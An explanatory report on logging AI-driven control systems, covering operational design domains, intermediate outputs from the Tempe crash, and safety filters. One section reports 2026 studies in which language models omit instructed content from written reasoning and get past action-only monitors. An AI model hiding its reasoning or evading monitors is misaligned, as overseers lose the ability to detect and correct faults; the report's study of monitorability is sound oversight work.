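Christensen and colleagues build the ODD from data instead. Every recorded operating state becomes an anchor point, and a kernel, a bell-shaped function, gives each anchor a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. For an anchor at a distance of d length scales, the score is

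αᵢ(x) = exp(−d²/2)

The scores then combine into one value, which they call the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The ∏ sign means that the terms for all anchors are multiplied together. The state x is inside the ODD when α(x) is at least the threshold ζ (zeta).

Suppose that one length scale at the invented plant is 1 °C of outdoor temperature or 0.3 MW of load, and the question is whether 34 °C with 7.8 MW is inside. One anchor lies at 33 °C and 7.8 MW, a distance of 1, and contributes 0.607. Another lies at 34 °C and 7.2 MW, a distance of 2, and contributes 0.135. Together they give

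α = 1 − (1 − 0.607)(1 − 0.135) = 0.66

With ζ = 0.5, the state is inside. If the only anchor were at 31 °C and 7.8 MW, at a distance of 3 from the state, α would be 0.011 and the state would be outside. A range check would give the same result in both cases.

Under the combination rule, many distant anchors can count as much as a few close ones. One hundred anchors at a distance of 3 would together give 0.67, slightly more than the two close ones. To counter this, Christensen and colleagues merge records that differ by less than the sensors can resolve, so a hundred readings of the same quiet night count once. They also set the length scales from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors, so the kernels get narrower as data accumulates. An isolated anchor gets a narrower kernel than one with many close neighbours. In a two-dimensional test with fixed kernels, the farthest point that the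 method wrongly accepted moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units outside the true boundary as anchors were added. With the adjusted kernels, that distance shrank to 0.1.

If the operator also has records of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD, the software narrows the most influential kernels until α is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01, at each of those points.

### Setting the threshold

The operator sets ζ using a procedure called split-conformal calibration. Before building the kernels, the operator sets aside some of the in-ODD records and chooses the maximum share of valid states that the test may wrongly exclude. With 999 held-out records and a limit of 1 percent, the software computes α for each record, sorts the results and takes the tenth lowest as ζ. A future valid state then falls below ζ with a probability of at most 1 percent. A 1 percent limit requires at least 99 held-out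 records.

At 288 decisions a day, a 1 percent false alarm rate still produces about three false alarms daily. The guarantee also does not limit how often the test accepts states that are outside the conditions the system was built for.

It also assumes that held-out and future records are interchangeable, as if all were drawn from the same pool. Plant data breaks this assumption. The readings at 14:05 and 14:10 are nearly identical, so a random split puts one among the anchors and the other in the held-out set, where it scores high. This makes ζ too high, and ordinary days next summer may fail the test. Dario and colleagues faced a similar problem with runway images and split their data by runway instead of by image. A plant operator could hold out whole weeks, though that leaves far fewer independent cases for calibration.

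Thresholds from this procedure can be very close to 1. In the aviation tests below, a 10 percent budget gave thresholds of 0.9923 and 0.9861, and the 0.66 from the worked example would have failed both. A logged α is therefore hard to interpret without the ζ that applied to it. Ordinary rounding can also erase differences between samples. In one of those tests, direct calculation gave an α of exactly 1 for 26 percent of the samples. The logarithm of 1 − α preserves these differences, so it is the better number to store.

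### Tests on synthetic and aviation data

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on shapes with known boundaries. They drew 1,000 anchors inside each shape, then scored 100,000 points from a larger area around it. They compared the method with five standard statistical methods and the convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the anchors. The figures below measure how well each method ranks points inside the shape above points outside it, with 1 as a perfect score.

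| Method | Half-plane | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Distance to nearest anchors | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

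The kernel method clearly beats the convex hull wherever the shape has a hole or a bend, but a Gaussian mixture, which fits a few overlapping bell curves to the data, scored higher on all five. Christensen and colleagues base their case for the kernel method on three properties rather than on better accuracy: the same data always gives the same region in whatever order it arrives, the score stays between 0 and 1, and known bad points are certain to stay outside. The first property is valuable in a record because an investigator can rebuild the test and get the same answer. But plain distance to the nearest anchors ranked the points almost as well, and an operator with no known bad points may find it easier to explain.

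The choice of threshold made a large difference. In five dimensions with ζ fixed at 0.5, the method accepted 86 percent of outside points. With calibrated thresholds, it rejected between 93.6 and 99.8 percent of outside points across the half-plane, ring and five-dimensional shapes. The share of valid points it wrongly excluded stayed close to the budget.

The aviation tests used two simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system, one advising pilots to climb or descend and the other advising them to turn. The anchors were 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively, and each test had a million samples. More than 99 percent of the samples that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the calibrated thresholds it accepted only 59 percent of the valid samples in the vertical test and 46 percent in the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of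 the ODD.

These figures are less useful to an operator than they seem. The reference ODD in both tests was a set of ranges with no relations between parameters, so a simple range check would have scored perfectly. Christensen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the plant's problem. They removed a region from the vertical data in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other's altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. Each value is in range on its own, but the combination is excluded. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of held-out points from that region, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent. After the team supplied points from the region as known bad examples, the kernel method's rate fell to 0.55 percent.

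### Expert ranges and data-driven tests

The kernel method identifies states the plant has been in, not states that are safe. If the operator ran the hall too hot all last summer, those states are anchors and count as inside, while a valid state that never occurred counts as outside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. They have not tested it with mislabelled data or with conditions that change between development and operation.

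Experts can include conditions that have not occurred yet, such as a cold night, and exclude others because they understand the physics. They can also write relations, such as "above 32 °C, no more than 7 MW", but only the ones they think of. Both results are worth logging because a disagreement between them is informative.

| | α at least ζ | α below ζ |
|---|---|---|
| **Within expert ranges** | Familiar conditions | Permitted, but little or no data nearby |
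| **Outside expert ranges** | The plant has often run beyond its declared limits | Unfamiliar and not permitted |

The lower left cell usually means that someone should review the ODD. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the specification only covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. Either the designers meant to leave those aircraft out or they missed a requirement.

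Dario and colleagues measured how well the two kinds of test work with a runway detector. Their expert-range monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. Their data-driven monitor compared four properties of each image, such as brightness, with the training images. The detector made an error on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
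|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranges | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Both | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |

The range monitor rejected 20.5 percent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught errors amounting to about 4.1 percent of all images, so the monitor was hardly better than chance at finding them. It can still be useful, because an ODD marks where the designers have evidence, and a model may work well beyond it. But an operator who takes "outside the ODD" to mean that the output was wrong will usually be mistaken, since about 78 percent of the rejected results were correct. About 20 percent of the accepted results were wrong, almost the same share as with no monitor, so being inside the ODD does not guarantee a correct output either.

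The results changed when the team degraded the images. Their ODD required clear weather, but the data supplied with the images did not include weather, so the range monitor could not check this requirement. Heavy artificial fog raised the detector's error rate to 29.3 percent but left every position reading unchanged. The image monitor caught nearly all of those errors (28.1 of the 29.3 percent), but it also rejected almost every image. A data-driven test can therefore detect a condition that no sensor measures, if the condition affects the inputs.

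### Drift in the input distribution

The tests so far check one state at a time. Drift detection compares batches of data, such as this month's readings and the training set. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and distinguishes drift in the inputs, drift in the predictions, and concept drift, in which the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

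Suppose a new customer runs large jobs at night, raising the invented plant's load from 4 MW to 7 MW for hours at a time. Every reading may be inside the ODD by both tests, but the model now often runs in conditions that were rare in training, so its average accuracy may fall. A drift test would detect this change but would almost certainly miss the single afternoon reading at 34 °C and 7.8 MW, one of 8,640 in a 30-day month. Operators therefore need drift tests as well as tests of individual readings. To make drift tests possible, Werner and colleagues add the expected distribution of each parameter to the ODD table.

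Concept drift is harder to find. If dirt builds up in a heat exchanger, the same weather and load will need more electricity, but neither α nor the distribution of inputs will change. In many applications the true outcome becomes known late or never, but the plant's operators can compare each forecast temperature with the measured one a few minutes later. A steady rise in forecast error under familiar conditions suggests that the plant itself has changed.

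Drift tests also raise many pointless alarms. A test that compares March with January will report a shift every year because the seasons change. Leest and colleagues stress that some shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift. In their example, a website's logs contain fewer visits from young users, and the cause could be a marketing campaign, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline. Each calls for a different response, but the statistics alone are not enough to identify the cause. The plant's log should therefore record sensor recalibrations, repairs and new equipment on the same timeline as the drift alerts.

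### False exits, missed exits and unlisted conditions

A false exit is an entry that reports the plant as outside its ODD when it was inside. If each exit hands control back to the old rule-based controller, false exits waste electricity, and staff who see three a day may stop reading them. Raising the exclusion budget produces more false exits, while lowering it lets more unfamiliar states through. Using α as a graded signal, as Christensen and colleagues suggest, can soften this trade-off. A moderate fall then produces a note in the log, and only a value below ζ produces an exit.

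Missed exits are more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a vehicle that still drives normally outside its ODD but could no longer bring itself to a safe stop, so a safe outcome after a fault may depend on luck. Bad data can also cause missed exits. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, making a state outside the ODD appear to be in the middle of it. Their remedy is to cross-check the data against an independent source. At the plant, a load meter that misses one of two power feeds could report 4.5 MW when the hall draws 9, and the utility's own meter could provide the cross-check.

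The hardest case is a condition that nobody listed. Suppose the invented plant sheds its heat through cooling towers, which rely on evaporation and so work less well in humid air. Its ODD includes temperature and load but not humidity. On a humid day at 30 °C and 6 MW, both values are in range and α is high, since the kernels measure distance only in the listed parameters. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" and warn that monitoring may not detect it, since designers who had known to look for it would have made it a parameter. Leaving any attribute out of the ODD table amounts to assuming it is harmless, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Werner and colleagues say developers have to validate that assumption.

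Operators can sometimes detect a parameter missing from the ODD by its effect on the results. A run of poor forecasts in apparently familiar conditions is a reason to look for one, but the search is possible only if the log holds more than the ODD requires. If the plant stored humidity only because the weather station supplied it, an engineer can still discover that the poor forecasts all fell on humid days. She can then add humidity to the next version of the ODD and recheck whether past decisions fell within it. The new results belong beside the original ones, under their own version number, so that an investigator can distinguish what the system reported at the time from what people worked out later.

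## Which intermediate outputs are needed to explain a decision?

When the hypothetical plant's inlet air reached 26.2 °C at 14:20, the outdoor temperature and the load were both within their declared ranges. Suppose the log also contains the temperature the software forecast for that time. If the forecast was 26.2 °C, the system allowed the higher temperature to make a saving, and changing that trade-off requires changing λ. If the forecast was 25.7 °C, this suggests that the model was wrong or that a valve did not move as commanded, and the valve's position reading shows which.

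The scores of the best options explain more. Suppose the controller picks the setting with the lowest score, and the chosen setting used 95 units of electricity. With λ = 10, its score was 95 + 10 × 0.2² = 95.4. The runner-up used 96 units and kept the air at 25.9 °C, so it scored 96. Under the old weight of 50, the chosen setting would have scored 97, and the controller would have picked the runner-up instead. An engineer with these figures can trace the warm afternoon to the weight change of 3 March.

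### What to keep at each stage

| Stage | What to keep | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or state estimate | Each object or quantity, its class or value, the sensor behind it, and every change of class | Whether the system missed something or misread it |
| Forecast | The predicted value or path, how far ahead it reaches, and its uncertainty | Whether the prediction or the choice was at fault |
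| Candidate plans | The best few, with each score split into its parts, and the constraints that ruled out the rest | How close the decision was, and what would have changed it |
| Chosen plan | The plan, when the software made it, and how long it applies | Whether a command came from a new decision or an old one |
| Timing | When the sensor measured, the calculation finished, the command left and the equipment responded | Whether the system acted on outdated information |
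| Control | Whether the policy, a backup controller or a person was in charge, and each transfer | Whose action it was |

Few readers need every candidate. For a system like that of Luo and colleagues, which has up to 100,000 candidates per step, the operator could record the top five and how many each constraint eliminated. When no candidate survives, the operator can use those counts to decide where to look for a contradiction.

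Timing matters most when a robot carries out one sequence of movements while computing the next, as some do. Gao and colleagues note that the designer then has to decide when to replace the earlier sequence in response to new observations. Each logged command should therefore identify the observation it was based on. The log should also distinguish attempted steps from confirmed ones, since a robot can close its gripper without grasping a cup.

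### Confidence scores

The confidence score that many learned components attach to their output is worth recording but easy to misread. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is moving at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. An obstruction hides part of the aisle from its sensors, leaving only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor. Its planner, working from an outdated map, proposes a shortcut with high confidence. The paper, whose author heads a company in this field, calls the result a silent failure, meaning that the robot keeps running normally while acting on a false picture of the world. The confidence score alone would reassure an investigator, but logging the map's age and the state of the sensors with it would reveal the problem.

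Operators should also check scores against actual outcomes. Suppose the hypothetical plant's software forecast 1,000 times that the air had a 90 percent chance of staying below 26 °C, and it stayed below that temperature 780 times. Until someone corrects the scores, a reader should treat "90 percent" as about 78 percent, and only in conditions like those of the check. The log should contain the original score and the version of any correction applied to it.

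For a component that sorts objects into classes, the operator should keep the score of every class, because a log of only the winning labels doesn't show whether a switch came from a near tie or a large change in scores. A switch from "vehicle" at 0.41 to "other" at 0.42 is a near tie, while a drop in the "vehicle" score from 0.95 to 0.02 suggests that something abrupt happened to the input or the software.

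### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the best public example of what intermediate outputs can explain. A test operator was behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

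The driving software combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It sorted each object into vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted a path from the object's past positions and an assumed goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the assumed goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

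| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
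| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alarm sounds; plan for gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

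The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It first treated her as stationary and then, if the label lasted, assumed she would move along the lane like traffic. It never correctly predicted her path across the road. The design also did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

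A second design rule delayed the response. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards it would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber's group told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

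The logged times and speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the late recognition reduced the room to stop. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision, and stopping in that distance needs more than 8 m/s² of braking. It was nearly 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds, when the software first output the label "bicycle". Stopping from there needs about 4 m/s², or about 5 if the braking builds up at the permitted rate. A correct path prediction 1.4 seconds earlier would therefore have left room to stop within the system's limits. The car travelled about 19 metres during the second in which the software withheld braking.

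### What inputs and commands would have missed

With only the raw sensor data, the car's speed and the commands to its brakes and steering, investigators could tell that something was in the road, but not whether the software had detected it, how the software had classified it, or where the software had predicted it would go. They would not see the repeated relabelling or the discarded history. They would also miss the one-second hold, because a system that suppresses braking sends the same commands as one that has detected nothing.

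The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alarm because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the logged plan, which is the only record that distinguishes the two explanations, the slowing could have been mistaken for a weak, late reaction to the woman.

Investigators might have regenerated the missing outputs if they had the exact software and complete sensor data, and if the replay was accurate. A log of faults would not have helped, because the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. The intermediate outputs show that the predicted path returned to "stationary" after the label changed, but investigators also needed the system's design to identify the rule behind this, and the company's explanation of the braking delay.

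The published timeline gives the chosen plan at 1.5 seconds but not the alternatives, and the chosen labels but not their scores, so a reader cannot tell whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second. A small communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. A log that records both the brake command and the brakes' response on the same clock would resolve such doubts.

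Uber's group had changed the software described here by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. The new system kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed braking, and it braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system had previously switched off, now stayed on. In the company's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the developer's own test of a known case, and it gives little indication of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

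### Who held control

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and the company's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A record of the software's detections and plans could not have established these findings. The software was formally driving until 0.02 seconds before impact, while the operator was responsible for stepping in. A record of the mode alone would have shown that the software was driving, but not whether the operator was in a position to step in.

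Three other records showed what the driver was doing. A camera facing her showed that she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

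Camera footage is limited evidence of what a person could have done. The forward video was darker than the actual scene, and the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. In a police test at the site under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, farther than the car travelled in its last nine seconds.

An earlier handover on the same trip left a much fuller record. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet, and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. For takeovers that the operator started, the tablet had two labels, one for a possible hazard and one for odd software behaviour. The record of any transfer of control should likewise include when the request was made, when the person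 acted, how they took over, and why.

The invented plant's log can record when an alarm appeared on the operator's screen, when she acknowledged it, and when she switched to the old rule-based controller. The plant does not need to film her. If she rejected a recommendation, her reason may be useful later. Gaube and colleagues describe developers looking for possible faults in air traffic control software by analysing which recommendations air traffic controllers accepted or rejected.

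### Tracing a wrong trajectory prediction

Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control to illustrate how experts can work backwards from a bad prediction. They propose logging the aircraft performance data, wind estimates and waypoint calculations behind each predicted trajectory. Waypoints are the fixed positions that define a route.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft flies at 450 knots relative to the air. The software assumes a 30-knot tailwind, so it predicts 480 knots over the ground and 80 nautical miles in ten minutes. The aircraft covers only 75. If the log contains only the predicted and actual positions, the five-mile shortfall could have several causes, such as a wrong wind estimate or the software skipping a waypoint and cutting off a bend in the route.

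An expert can use the intermediate values to check each cause separately. If the logged tailwind is 30 knots and weather data shows almost none, the wind accounts for the whole error. She can rerun the prediction with the corrected wind to see whether the error disappears. If the wind was right, she can recalculate the distance between waypoints and look for the missing bend. The response depends on the cause, because a bad wind estimate may affect every aircraft in the area, whereas a missing waypoint affects one route. Similar reports from controllers in neighbouring sectors would support the wind explanation.

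The expert needs the wind value that the software used. The best estimate available afterwards is a different number, and if the log stored only that estimate, the expert would not see the mistake.

### Systems without readable stages

In both examples, engineers had divided the software into steps whose outputs people could read. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into commands without such steps. Gao and colleagues describe robot models in which one shared network takes in images and instructions and produces the action. If such a network had driven the Tempe car, there might have been no changing label or predicted path to log.

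The operator can still save activations, the numbers that the units inside the network produce for a given input. Activations record part of the calculation exactly, but they have no labels, and their meaning depends on the version of the network that produced them.

A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, such as whether a person is in the road. If a probe detects a pedestrian 2.6 seconds before a crash and the network does not brake, this suggests that the information was present inside the network and that the fault lies in how the network used it. This is not proof, because the probe may have learned to recognise something that usually accompanies pedestrians, such as street lighting. Testing the probe on pedestrians in unlit streets and on empty lit streets would help check for this.

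Even an accurate probe cannot show that the network relied on the fact. To test whether it did, an engineer changes the activations that encode the fact, reruns the decision and checks whether the command changes. Luo and colleagues used a simpler version of this test and found that their model made little use of its own actions.

After-the-fact explanations start from the output, and a common type marks the parts of an image that most affected the command. This can reveal, for instance, that a steering decision depended on a shadow. But it describes how sensitive the output was to that image, which readers can easily mistake for the reasons behind the decision. Jia and colleagues' analysis of their sepsis policy highlighted sensible medical factors but could not have revealed an abrupt change in dose. Gaube and colleagues caution more generally that explanations do not guarantee real understanding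 or reliable intervention.

Designers can also train the network to produce readable outputs, such as a map of detected objects, alongside its command. These are easier to use than activations, but the command may not depend on them. In that case, the map can be correct while the robot acts on something else. The design record should state whether the network uses each logged output to compute the command.

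### Written reasoning from language models

Some robots plan with a language model, and many such models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the ideal intermediate output because anyone can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a unique opportunity for safety but acknowledges that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

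*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (which steps it took). If a delivery robot takes the longer of two corridors, its chain of thought may correctly show that it compared both routes but omit what made it choose the longer one.

Evidence that this record is becoming less reliable has grown during 2026. In March, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible were weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*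 (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AISI tested such omissions only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how common they are in ordinary use. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes some of the decline as faster than expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better basic training and some changes in network design help models reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

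The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less useful and gave them extra training that rewarded reasoning informative about the model's own output. The reasoning became more useful in all three. An operator who buys a model from a supplier usually cannot do this training, and may not receive the full text of the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning, while some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is a separate text, also written by a model, and may omit the step an investigator needs.

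These studies concern language models in general, and none shows how often a robot's written reasoning differs from what drives its movements. This probably depends on how the robot is built. If the language model writes "go to aisle 4, then stop" and a separate controller receives only that sentence, the sentence directs the movement, though the reasons written before it may be incomplete. If one network produces both the text and the motor commands, the text may have little effect on the movement. An engineer can test this in simulation by editing the text and checking whether the robot moves differently.

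Written reasoning is worth logging, labeled as full text or a summary, but investigators should check it against other evidence. If it includes "the aisle is clear", the lidar data from that moment can confirm or refute that claim.

### Logging internals or only behaviour

Given these problems, an operator might prefer to log only behaviour: what the sensors measured, what the system commanded and what happened next. Behaviour causes harm, and anyone can compare it with a limit without understanding the model. Or's proposed safety check, for example, needs the proposed action, the estimated state and the constraints, but can treat the model as a black box. Records of behaviour also remain comparable when the operator changes supplier, whereas a probe trained on one network may be useless on its replacement. And because these records contain no explanations, an investigator cannot be misled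 by a plausible one that had no influence on the decision.

This is a good argument for always recording behaviour, but a weaker one for recording nothing else. The Tempe engineers had at least three separate faults to correct, in the tracking, the path prediction and the braking rule, and a record of behaviour would have shown them only that the car failed to brake. Watching actions alone is also a limited safeguard. In AISI's simulated tests, recent language models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This is less of a concern for a cooling controller that chooses among temperature settings than for a robot that plans with a language model.

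The value of internal records depends on their link to the command. The invented plant computes its choice from the forecasts and scores, so logging them captures the basis of the decision and adds only a few numbers every five minutes. An operator with such a system has little reason to leave them out. Activations are harder to justify recording routinely, because few people can interpret them and using them in an investigation requires further tests. For an end-to-end network, the better default is to keep the exact inputs, the model version and any random seeds, so that specialists can regenerate the activations after an incident if needed. Saving activations makes sense around rare events, or where a rerun does not reproduce the original command.

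## What should be recorded when a safety limit is approached, crossed or overridden?

The guardrail checks each setting that the invented plant's software chooses before the plant acts on it. The operator's record of that check should depend on how the guardrail works. The guardrail may apply fixed bounds to commands, switch to a simpler backup controller, or change a command just enough to keep the plant safe.

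### Fixed bounds on commands

Suppose the plant's chilled water must stay between 10 and 16 °C. If the policy proposes a temperature outside this range, the guardrail replaces it with the nearest permitted one, so a proposal of 17 °C becomes a command of 16 °C.

Luo and colleagues used bounds of this kind, such as 40 to 52 °F for chilled water. The guardrail needs no forecast to apply them, so they hold even when the model forecasts badly. But they don't change with conditions. Water at 16 °C may be cool enough on a winter night but too warm on a hot afternoon with a full hall, and bounds strict enough for that afternoon waste electricity for the rest of the year. Gamble and Gao accepted a similar trade-off at Google, where they confined their system to a narrower operating range than it could have used.

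The log needs both the proposed value (17 °C) and the executed one (16 °C). Without the proposed value, nobody can tell how often the policy proposed something warmer. If the executed value is missing, a model later trained on the log will attribute the effects of 16 °C water to 17 °C. The executed value should come from the equipment, since other software may change the command before it arrives. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the local management system could modify an action after the learned controller had sent it.

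### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, uses a monitor to choose between a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust and a simple one that they understand well.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety from its current state.
3. If it could, the learned controller's command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.
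4. The learned controller gets control back only when the system is well inside the safe region.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested this design on a small rover and an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. For the pendulum, they calculated an index that is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region where they estimated the backup could still recover it. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and switched back only when it fell below 0.1, so the two controllers did not keep alternating. In the published example, someone pushed the rod, the learned controller drove it towards instability, and the backup restored its balance.

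The monitor also checked that the neural network's commands arrived on time. Over 10,000 measurements, the full calculation took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A switch could mean that the rod was close to falling or that the computer was late, which require different fixes. The log should record what triggered each switch, the state at that moment and when control switched back.

The rover drove along a corridor with three zones around the vehicle. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, the team simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands.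 The zone speed limits slowed the rover in the bends and on part of the straight, and it finished the course without stopping.

Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and do not say how many safety tests they ran, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. They recorded no false stops or missed obstacles, but they had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor two metres wide. The pendulum's monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have put the rod beyond recovery before the switch, although this never happened in the experiments. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the software separating the two controllers.

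### Making the smallest safe change

A safety filter predicts the result of a proposed command and, if the result is too close to a limit, replaces the command with the nearest acceptable one. For the invented plant, let h be the margin between the inlet temperature T and the hard limit:

h = 27 − T

The filter then requires

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h

where γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. At T = 26.0 °C the margin is 1 °C. With γ = 0.3, at least 0.7 °C of it must remain, so the next temperature may be at most 26.3 °C.

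Suppose the chilled water is at 14.0 °C, and each extra degree would raise the inlet air by 0.5 °C within five minutes. The policy proposes 15.0 °C, which would bring the air to 26.5 °C. The filter lowers the setting to 14.6 °C, the closest value that keeps the forecast at or below 26.3 °C. If the equipment accepts only half-degree steps, the filter has to choose 14.5 °C.

If the policy keeps proposing warmer water, the margin can shrink from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 °C over the next three decisions, but it never reaches zero. At 24 °C, the rule allows a rise of 0.9 °C in one step. The hall rarely warms that fast, so the filter seldom acts outside the guardrail zone. If the air is already at 27.4 °C, h is −0.4, and the rule requires the air to cool to 27.28 °C or lower by the next decision.

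This assumes accurate forecasts. If they can be 0.2 °C too low, the filter has to keep the forecast at or below 26.1 °C, which means water at 14.2 °C. Luo and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by training ten versions of their model and adding the standard deviation of the ten predictions to the forecast before comparing it with an upper limit. This leaves a larger margin when the models disagree, but doesn't help when all ten are wrong in the same way. A stricter version requires an action to satisfy the constraints in every state the system might plausibly be in. Whichever method the operator uses, the log should show the forecast and the allowance for error separately.

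Sometimes no setting satisfies the rule, for example after a sudden jump in computing load. The filter then needs a fallback, such as the coldest permitted water, and operators should record that the filter found no acceptable action.

Filters also need a usable model of the process. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes using thermodynamic models for this, including while the policy is still learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites a study in which, after initial training by imitation, correcting the policy's actions reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to the reward.

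### The log entry

For the decision above, the invented plant's log might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and version | 16:10; release 41 |
| State | Inlet air 26.0 °C; chilled water 14.0 °C |
| Proposed action | Chilled water at 15.0 °C |
| Prediction | 26.5 °C at 16:15; no allowance for error |
| Active limit | At most 26.3 °C at 16:15 (γ = 0.3; hard limit 27 °C) |
| Margin | 0.2 °C over the filter's limit; 0.5 °C below the hard limit |
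| Decision | Modified |
| Executed action | Chilled water at 14.6 °C; prediction 26.3 °C |
| Later outcome | 26.4 °C at 16:15, also the highest reading in the interval |
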